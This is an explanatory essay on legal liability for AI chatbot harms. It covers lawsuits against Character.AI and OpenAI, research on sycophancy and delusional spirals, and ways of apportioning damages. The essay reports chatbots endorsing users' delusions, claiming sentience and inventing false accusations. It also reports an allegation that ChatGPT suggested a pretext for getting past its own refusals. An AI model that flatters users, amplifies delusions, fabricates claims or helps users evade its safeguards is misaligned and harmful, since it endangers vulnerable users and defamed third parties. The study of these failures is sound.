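In *Garcia*, Conway held that Character.AI was a product "so far as plaintiff's claims arise from defects" in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions in it. Her examples of defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the model's output was speech. Goldman calls this plainly wrong because strings of words are speech, and the free speech group FIRE calls her First Amendment analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies,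 Inc*. They are right that a chatbot's sentences are speech in the ordinary sense, but a company may still be liable for some kinds of speech, such as libel.

The reasoning in *Lemmon* suggests sorting the alleged defects by whether the company could fix them without changing what the model says. The company could check ages, limit session length or alert a parent without doing so, but training a model to stop endorsing delusions would change what it tells people. Endorsing delusions is the most important alleged defect in Soelberg's case, and it is also the hardest to separate from content.

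Goldman also argues that an app cannot be defective for failing to check users' ages, because the First Amendment bars the government from requiring such checks. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month after the *Garcia* ruling, when it upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

In San Francisco, OpenAI argues instead that ChatGPT is a service and that product liability law does not apply to it. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that courts are divided over whether software is a product. Some claimants also treat ChatGPT as a service. The insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in March 2026 over a person who had used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit without a lawyer, and its complaint describes the company as a service provider that practised law without a licence. If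 OpenAI wins this argument, the families would keep their negligence claims but would have to prove that the company was careless.

### How agreement builds up

Training with human feedback can reward a model for agreeing with users even when they are wrong, because the people who rate sample answers tend to prefer those that agree with them. Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Soelberg used, because it flattered people too much. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. That version was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain conversations that lasted months, but it shows how much a change in training can alter the way a model responds to users.

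A chatbot's memory feature carries a user's beliefs from one conversation into the next. Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that she thinks her builder, Peter Holt, has stolen her deposit, and the system saves a note that Holt stole it, leaving out her doubt. A week later, she asks about a crack in the kitchen wall. The system adds the note before her question without showing it to her, and the model replies that someone who defrauded her probably cut corners on the plaster too. Anna may take this as a second opinion, although it rests only on her own suspicion.

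A long conversation can have the same effect without stored notes. A model generates each word based on everything already in the conversation, including its own replies. If it has agreed nine times that Holt is a criminal, agreeing a tenth time fits the text better than expressing doubt. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. That admission helps the families show that the company knew of the risk, although OpenAI made it after Adam Raine's death.

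### What researchers have measured

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, which gives a company a commercial reason not to fix the problem. But the experiments involved ordinary disagreements and did not test whether a chatbot can make a healthy person delusional.

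*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), by Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, tested situations closer to those in the lawsuits. They ran eight models through 16 scripted 12-turn conversations in which an imaginary user became steadily more delusional. They scored each reply from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for amplifying it. The average was 0.91, so the typical reply went along with the user. Models offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one, and did worse when the script hinted at a danger without stating it. The shared scripts make the models comparable, but they can't show whether the replies would strengthen a real person's delusions. Providers have since replaced many of the models.

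In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. About 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and in 21.2 percent of the chatbots' messages the model misrepresented itself as sentient. Claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. The length may have caused them, or people may have kept talking because the chatbot seemed alive. The study had no comparison group of unharmed users.

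*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that agreement tended to rise most when a model had a stored profile of the user.

These results support the claim that the models are known to agree with users excessively, which matters for design and foreseeability. They are much weaker evidence on whether Soelberg would have killed his mother without ChatGPT. To decide that, a jury would need his history and complete chat logs.

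### The user's part

In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI cited its terms, which bar anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and bar all users from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. A contract is a weak defence against a child's claim, because minors can usually cancel their contracts. OpenAI can't use the terms as a defence against Adams's estate, because she never agreed to them.

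Misuse is a better argument, and it resembles xAI's case against the man who altered photographs with Grok. But product law normally excuses a maker only for misuse it could not have foreseen, and people in distress predictably tell a chatbot about it. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Adam's parents add that ChatGPT suggested a pretext for getting past its own refusals. If a jury accepts that, the company can hardly argue that it could not have foreseen his use of the pretext.

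OpenAI can dispute causation by arguing that a user who was already suicidal or paranoid might have suffered the same harm without ChatGPT, and Lyons concedes in the complaint that Soelberg was ready to believe what he read. The usual reply is that a wrongdoer is liable even to an unusually vulnerable victim if the wrong caused the injury or made it worse. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit that depends on this argument, in which a man says that he brought intense delusions to ChatGPT and that it made them worse. Even if illness does not defeat a claim, a jury may consider the user's own conduct when it sets the damages.

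The oldest of these defences is that someone else's choice came between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions where the defendant had a duty to prevent it or could foresee it. They find even more readily that a crime against someone else breaks the chain. OpenAI is relying on this defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

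The company's own records are part of the evidence of what it could have known. The Raines allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content while the conversations continued. OpenAI says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, which suggests that a safeguard was operating, but also that the system detected a danger each time and kept responding. A provider could end such a conversation, tell a parent or have an employee read it, though each step would sometimes intrude on a user who was only writing a story.

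Relying too heavily on such records is risky, because a company that does not look for warning signs will have no records of them to produce. A design claim partly corrects for this, since the family can argue that the lack of monitoring was itself the defect.

A warning about a particular user makes it harder for the provider to call the danger unforeseeable. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing. As with the Amsterdam order against Grok, the judge could act without deciding who was to blame for what had already happened.

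### Whom the users blame

Character.AI adds a third contributor, the person who sets up the character. That person must write a name and a greeting and may add a long description. The company's model produces the replies from this text. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,468 of these descriptions and 2,078 Reddit posts by users.

The paper found that users disagreed about who was responsible when a chatbot behaved badly. Some users blamed the company. Others blamed the character's creator, and one complained that the person "doesn't understand how to use character.ai correctly". Others suspected the user and asked what he had done to provoke the reply. Some creators put disclaimers in their greetings saying that they did not fully control the character.

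Reddit posters are not typical users, and Kieserman and colleagues did not count how many held each view. The posters' opinions also would not bind a court. The study is more useful as evidence of what users expect. Some posters complained that a chatbot had turned sexual without any prompting, while many more wanted fewer restrictions and some exchanged ways around the filters. A company can cite those who wanted fewer restrictions as evidence that users choose this content knowingly, but it could not say that of those who complained, or of a 14-year-old. The company behind the chatbot announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18.

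### When the company cannot pay

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, Futurism reported that month. Investors had once valued it at more than $1 billion. In early December the company said a buyer had won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company and makes claimants share its remaining assets. Lenders with security over those assets are paid first, and injured people usually have no such security. The buyer of a bankrupt company's assets often takes them free of old claims, so the chatbots can keep running while the families have no claim on the chatbots' earnings. If Character.AI went bankrupt, any unpaid part of its January settlements could also be at risk.

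Google being a defendant therefore matters more than it did in 2025. If the firm that supplied the model shares liability, a victim can still collect from it when the chatbot company is bankrupt. If Goldman is right that sharing liability this way goes too far, a family with a good case against the bankrupt company could win and receive very little.

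## Dividing the damages: one case worked under different rules

When several parties are to blame and one cannot pay, as with Character.AI after its collapse, the rule for dividing damages determines who bears that party's share. On the same facts, a victim may recover everything he lost under one rule and less than half of it under another.

In a slight variation on Anna Lund's story, her builder, Peter Holt, has repaid her deposit three weeks late, and she knows it. She tells a chatbot this and asks for a review that will make people angry. The model writes that Holt kept the money and has done the same to other customers. Anna glances at the review and posts it. The review website puts it on its front page and leaves it there after Holt complains, and he loses $100,000 of business.

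Suppose a court finds all three liable and assigns 60 percent of the fault to Anna, 30 percent to the provider and 10 percent to the website. Anna has no money. Assume for now that the website has no immunity, although in the United States Section 230 would probably protect it.

### Who pays when Anna cannot

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The provider pays $30,000 and the website $10,000. Anna owes $60,000 that Holt will never collect, so he bears most of the loss. Colorado has this rule, and its Court of Appeals held in 2023 that state law requires a court to divide liability this way even when it cannot divide the harm.

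Joint and several liability lets Holt collect the whole $100,000 from the provider. The provider can recover $10,000 from the website, but its claim against Anna is worthless, so it pays $90,000, three times its share. Holt could instead collect from the website, which would recover $30,000 from the provider and pay the remaining $70,000, though it bears 10 percent of the fault. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes the traditional version in Pennsylvania, where a victim could take the full judgment from one wrongdoer but could not then pursue the others.

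It seems arbitrary for Holt's choice to decide which company pays Anna's share. Some systems avoid this by reassigning any share that can't be collected. Bublick (2008), in *Upside Down?*, cites a 2002 model law that does this. If the two companies split Anna's $60,000 in proportion to their own fault, three to one, the provider pays $75,000 in total and the website $25,000.

| Rule | Provider pays | Website pays | Holt bears |
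|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $30,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several, Holt collects from the provider | $90,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, Holt collects from the website | $30,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, with Anna's share reassigned | $75,000 | $25,000 | $0 |

Supporters of several liability think it unfair to make a company pay for someone else's fault. The usual reply is that somebody has to bear Anna's share, and Holt did nothing wrong. Bublick adds that a "fair share" is a policy choice that cannot be calculated, and that one party's responsibility does not shrink because another behaved worse. The reply is persuasive for the provider, whose model wrote the accusation, but less so for the website if 10 percent of the fault can cost it $70,000.

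Many American states mix the two rules. In some, a defendant becomes jointly liable only if its share reaches about half, so neither company here would be jointly liable. In California, Proposition 51, a 1986 ballot measure, makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses but only severally liable for noneconomic losses, such as humiliation and injury to reputation. If $80,000 of Holt's damages were for lost contracts and $20,000 for humiliation, he could collect up to $86,000 from the provider, which is the full $80,000 plus 30 percent of the $20,000.

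### When the user is the victim

Now suppose that Anna owns a café and suffers the loss herself. She tells the chatbot, truthfully, that the café closed for a week because of a burst pipe, and asks for a lively post about the reopening. The model adds a false statement that the café had rats. She posts it without reading to the end, the website promotes it, and the café loses $100,000 in trade. The shares of fault are the same as before.

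Comparative fault reduces Anna's damages by 60 percent, her own share of the fault, so she can recover at most $40,000. Under joint and several liability, she could collect all of that from the provider. Her lack of money no longer affects anyone else, because she must bear her own share of the loss.

In many states she would get nothing, because a claimant loses the whole claim once her share of the fault reaches 50 percent, or 51 percent in some states. A claimant who was 49 percent at fault would receive $51,000, but if the jury shifted two more percentage points of blame from the company to her, she would receive nothing. A few states still apply the older rule of contributory negligence, under which any fault by the victim defeats an ordinary negligence claim.

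California has no such cut-off. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) quotes the state's basic rule, under which people are liable for their carelessness "except so far as" the injured person brought the injury on themselves. California's courts read those words as calling for damages to be reduced in proportion to the injured person's share of the fault. A misuse defence may therefore reduce the damages against a chatbot company even if it doesn't defeat the claim.

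### How courts choose the percentages

The American Law Institute wrote the apportionment volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* because nearly every state had adopted comparative liability. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Its restatements do not bind courts, but many courts follow them.

Section 8 of that volume, as Bublick quotes it, gives two factors. One is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including "any awareness or indifference" towards the risk and any intent to cause the harm. The other is "the strength of the causal connection" between that conduct and the harm.

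Anna knew that Holt had repaid her, so she would have noticed the false accusation if she had read the review properly. She also asked for something that would make people angry. A jury would want to know whether the provider had tested requests like hers and whether it knew that its model tended to invent accusations in response. The website probably first learned of the problem from Holt's complaint.

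The provider looks worse on causation than on conduct, because its model wrote the sentence that frightened customers away. The website's front page brought most of the readers, though the website did not write the sentence.

Bublick finds that these factors yield "no obvious set of percentages" and that appeal courts usually defer to the jury. Another jury could reasonably have chosen 45 percent for Anna and 45 percent for the provider. Under an earlier model law, a court could also consider the parties' "superior or inferior capacities", which would count against a company able to test thousands of prompts and in favour of a teenage user.

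### A deliberate lie beside a careless safeguard

Anna was careless in the original case. If she had instead asked the chatbot to write that Holt steals deposits, knowing it was false, most people would raise her share well above 60 percent, though juries do not always reason that way.

In 1993 terrorists drove a van full of explosives into the car park under the World Trade Center. The building's owner, the Port Authority, had rejected its own experts' advice to close the car park to the public. In 2005 a jury assigned 32 percent of the responsibility to the terrorists and 68 percent to the Port Authority. A trial judge and an appeal court upheld the verdict, which newspapers called irrational. New York's highest court ended the case in 2011 on the separate ground that the Port Authority had governmental immunity for its security decisions.

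Bublick found similar results elsewhere. An Arizona jury assigned 25 percent of the responsibility for two murders to the murderer and 75 percent to an emergency operator who had given a call too low a priority. Bublick defends such verdicts because they divide only civil responsibility, and criminal courts punish the attacker separately. Courts have overturned some of these verdicts, particularly when the jury assigned the criminal less than 5 percent.

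She would prefer juries not to make the comparison, and gives the example of a landlord who fails to repair a front door. If snow blows in and a tenant slips, the landlord pays for the whole injury. If a careless delivery man knocks the snow in, the landlord might pay half. If a criminal walks in and chases the tenant, who falls, the landlord might pay a fifth. His failure was the same each time, and the tenants had warned him about intruders. Under several liability, an AI provider with a weak filter would similarly owe less to the victims of malicious users than to the victims of careless ones.

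Under section 14 of the Restatement, a party that is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. With the original percentages, the provider would owe Holt $90,000 even in a state that otherwise applies several liability.

Which rule applies depends on what the provider did wrong. If it negligently ignored evidence that people were using its chatbot to write malicious reviews, section 14 seems to fit. If its only fault was to release a model that exaggerates, it did not fail to guard against deliberate lies in particular, so it would owe $30,000. Lawyers are likely to argue over which of these describes the provider's fault, because $60,000 depends on it.

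### Sharing the harm with the Shapley value

Economists have a method for calculating how much harm each party added. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to share the value that a group creates together. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies it to damages.

The method needs an estimate of the harm that each possible group would have caused. Suppose that Anna's own clumsy review would have cost Holt $20,000. With the model's help but no promotion by the website, her review would have cost him $60,000. With the website's promotion but no help from the model, it would have cost him $30,000. With both, it cost him $100,000, the actual harm. Any group without Anna would have caused no harm, because there would have been no review.

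A party's share under the Shapley value is the harm it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over all six possible orders. If Anna joins first, then the provider, then the website, she adds $20,000 and the other two add $40,000 each. If the website joins first, it adds nothing, because there is no review to promote.

| Order of joining | Anna adds | Provider adds | Website adds |
|---|---|---|---|
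| Anna, provider, website | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Anna, website, provider | $20,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 |
| Provider, Anna, website | $60,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Website, Anna, provider | $30,000 | $70,000 | $0 |
| Provider, website, Anna | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Website, provider, Anna | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$55,000** | **$30,000** | **$15,000** |

The general formula for the share of party i is:

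share of i = sum over every group S containing i of [(s − 1)! × (n − s)! ÷ n!] × [v(S) − v(S without i)]

Here n is the number of parties, s is the number in the group, and v is the harm that a group would have caused. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 6, and 0! counts as 1. The provider adds harm to only two groups. It adds $40,000 to Anna alone, weighted by one sixth, and $70,000 to Anna and the website together, weighted by one third. The weighted total is $30,000.

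Ferey and Dehez favour the method because the shares add up to the whole damage and parties who contribute equally pay equally. They also argue that no party or group should pay less than the damage it would have caused without the others, or more than it added to the total. By these limits, the provider in Holt's case should pay no more than $70,000 and the website no more than $40,000. The court's original shares of 60, 30 and 10 percent also fall within the limits, so both divisions are defensible, though the website pays 50 percent more under one than under the other.

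Courts applying the ordinary "but for" test ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant. The test fails if two fires reach a house together and either would have destroyed it, because each person responsible can say the house would have burned anyway. Under the Shapley value, each owes half the damages. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, extend the method to such cases, and *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) applies it to companies that fixed prices together.

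### What Anna could have done without the model

The results depend heavily on what would have happened without one or more of the parties. Suppose Anna could have written an equally damaging lie without the model. She would then have cost Holt $60,000 alone and $100,000 with the website, and the model would have added nothing. The shares become $80,000 for Anna, nothing for the provider and $20,000 for the website.

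Suppose instead that Anna could not have written anything harmful without the model. She and the provider are then equally necessary, and each pays about $43,300, while the website pays about $13,300. The provider's share therefore ranges from nothing to $43,300 depending on how well Anna can write on her own, even though its model wrote the same sentence each time. A court would also have to estimate how many customers would have believed a clumsier review, and Holt's lawyer and the provider's would no doubt offer very different estimates.

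The split also depends on the number of parties. If the provider had licensed its model from another firm, and the review needed both firms, their combined share would rise from $30,000 to about $41,700, even though the harm would be the same. Judges would therefore need a reason from outside the method for counting the two firms separately.

### Why a causal share is not blame

Anna's Shapley share would be the same if she had lied deliberately instead of carelessly, because none of the harm estimates would change. Similarly, a provider that spent years on safeguards would get the same share as one that had none, if both models produced the same output. A company can contribute to a harm without doing anything wrong, and a negligence claim against it would then fail.

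Ferey and Dehez address this by adding weights for fault. They compare their method with section 26 of the Restatement, under which a court first divides the damage by who caused which part, and then divides each shared part by responsibility. English judges did much the same in *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001). Mrs Webb had fallen on her employer's badly maintained forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The judges put the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the further damage from the amputation at £112,008. The bank bore all of the damage from the fall and 25 percent of the damage from the amputation, a total of £81,947, and the hospital trust bore the remaining £84,006.

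The same steps give a third answer for Holt. Anna alone bears the $20,000 that she would have caused without the others. She and the provider split the further $40,000 that took both of them to cause, 60 to 30. She and the website split the $10,000 that took both of them to cause, 60 to 10. All three share the remaining $30,000 by their full percentages. Anna then owes about $73,240, the provider $22,330 and the website $4,430.

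Both companies owe considerably less under this calculation than they would if the 60, 30 and 10 percent shares applied to the whole loss. The reduction may be too large. Under section 8, a jury already considers the strength of each causal connection when it sets the percentages, so this calculation could count causation twice. Weights based only on blame would avoid this, but juries do not normally report blame and causation separately.

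Dehez and Ferey's *How to share joint liability* (2013) shows that any division within their limits corresponds to some set of weights, so it is easier to rule out bad divisions with this method than to identify the right one. The method also may not give the best incentives in this case. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) finds that it does when the parties act simultaneously, but Anna, the provider and the website acted one after another. Ferey and Dehez accept that fairness and deterrence can conflict.

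### Measuring how much the human decides

Douer and Meyer (2018) take an engineering approach in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measuring how much of a system's behaviour comes from its human operator. Their main example is a weapon that selects targets and waits for a person's approval.

They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is highest when every outcome is equally likely and zero when the outcome is certain. Human responsibility is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once you know everything the machine did, divided by the uncertainty there was before:

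responsibility = H(outcome, given the machine's behaviour) ÷ H(outcome)

A result of 1 means the outcome does not depend on the machine, and 0 means the machine alone determines it. Suppose the review website has software that recommends publishing half of all reviews and rejecting the rest, and an employee makes the final decision. If she overrules one in ten recommendations of each kind, her responsibility is about 0.47. If she overrules one in a hundred, it is about 0.08. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's share is often low even when she makes the final decision, so keeping a human "in the loop" may achieve little.

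This result is useful for designing a system or testing a company's claim that its staff supervise the software, but it is a poor basis for dividing Holt's damages. The measure averages over many decisions and assumes the system's behaviour stays stable, whereas the court has to deal with one review. An employee who checked every recommendation carefully and agreed with all of them would score zero, even though she could have stopped any of them. The Shapley value would assign her a share if rejecting the review would have prevented the harm.

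Anna's role is also different, because her prompt shaped what the model wrote before she decided whether to post it. A measure designed for people responding to a machine does not capture her role well.

### The European product liability rules

Some laws settle part of the division before any court considers the facts. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). The text the Council of the European Union adopted expressly includes software among products.

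Holt could not use the Directive to recover his lost business. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional use. It does not cover damage to reputation, or financial loss that does not result from one of the listed harms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that lose their users' money.

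If the review made Holt clinically depressed, the earnings he lost because of the illness could count as damage. He would still have to show that the model was defective. The provider might reply that the harm came from information, which the Directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. It is unclear how far that exclusion protects the provider of a system that writes its own text.

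Suppose Holt succeeds and his damages are again $100,000. Under Article 13, a contribution by a third party such as Anna does not reduce the provider's liability, so the provider owes him the full amount, though national law may let it recover from her afterwards. If another manufacturer is also liable, such as the firm that supplied a defective model, Article 12 makes that manufacturer and the provider jointly and severally liable to Holt. A review website that neither makes nor supplies the chatbot would normally fall outside the Directive.

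If Anna herself is the injured person, a court may reduce or remove the provider's liability because of her own fault. The Directive sets no percentages and no cut-off at 50 percent. If the liable companies are insolvent, governments may use compensation schemes to pay victims, but they do not have to.

National law still largely governs claims outside the Directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who favours new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over whether to revive AI liability rules.

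### California's ban on blaming the model

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes the law as a simple guardrail. Krell, who wrote the law, was thinking partly of chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves.

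The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence. Air Canada had tried a version of it before a Canadian tribunal, claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for promising a passenger a discount. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars.

Business groups worried that the law would also stop companies from arguing that others were at fault. The California Legislature amended *AB 316* (2025) that September to clarify which defences remained. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

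In Holt's case, the provider can therefore argue that Anna is 60 percent responsible, but it cannot ask the jury to assign part of the blame to the model. The same ban applies to Anna because she used the AI. Without the ban, a jury could assign half the responsibility to the model and halve everyone else's share. Under several liability, Holt would then collect only $20,000 from the two companies.

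### Contracts that move the loss

A provider's terms of use may include an indemnity clause, which requires the user to reimburse the provider for claims that outsiders bring over her use of the chatbot. Such a clause affects only what the provider can claim from Anna afterwards, not what Holt collects.

Without an indemnity clause, a provider that has paid Holt in full can seek Anna's $60,000 share from her. With a broad clause, it could also seek the $30,000 that reflects its own fault. Neither claim is worth anything if she has no money. xAI may face the same problem in its suit against Terry Harwood for breach of its terms if he cannot pay. The clause matters more when the user is a solvent business. But courts often read indemnities narrowly when a company wants to be repaid for its own negligence, and consumer law may invalidate them.

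In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants, provided they used the built-in safeguards. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan, by contrast, leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

Under the European Directive, a manufacturer cannot use such a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. But a company that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm, in which case the company bears the loss itself.

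### Proposals in Congress

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change the provider's share of the damages in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design or inadequate warnings. It would also restrict contract terms that limit a developer's liability. The bill would make it easier to sue the provider in a case like the café owner's, although her own carelessness could still reduce her damages.

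Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use AI in their work, if the developers publish specified information about their models. It would not affect Anna, an ordinary customer. But if a lawyer had used the chatbot to draft a letter accusing Holt of theft, the provider might owe nothing, and the lawyer or Holt would bear its 30 percent. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them.
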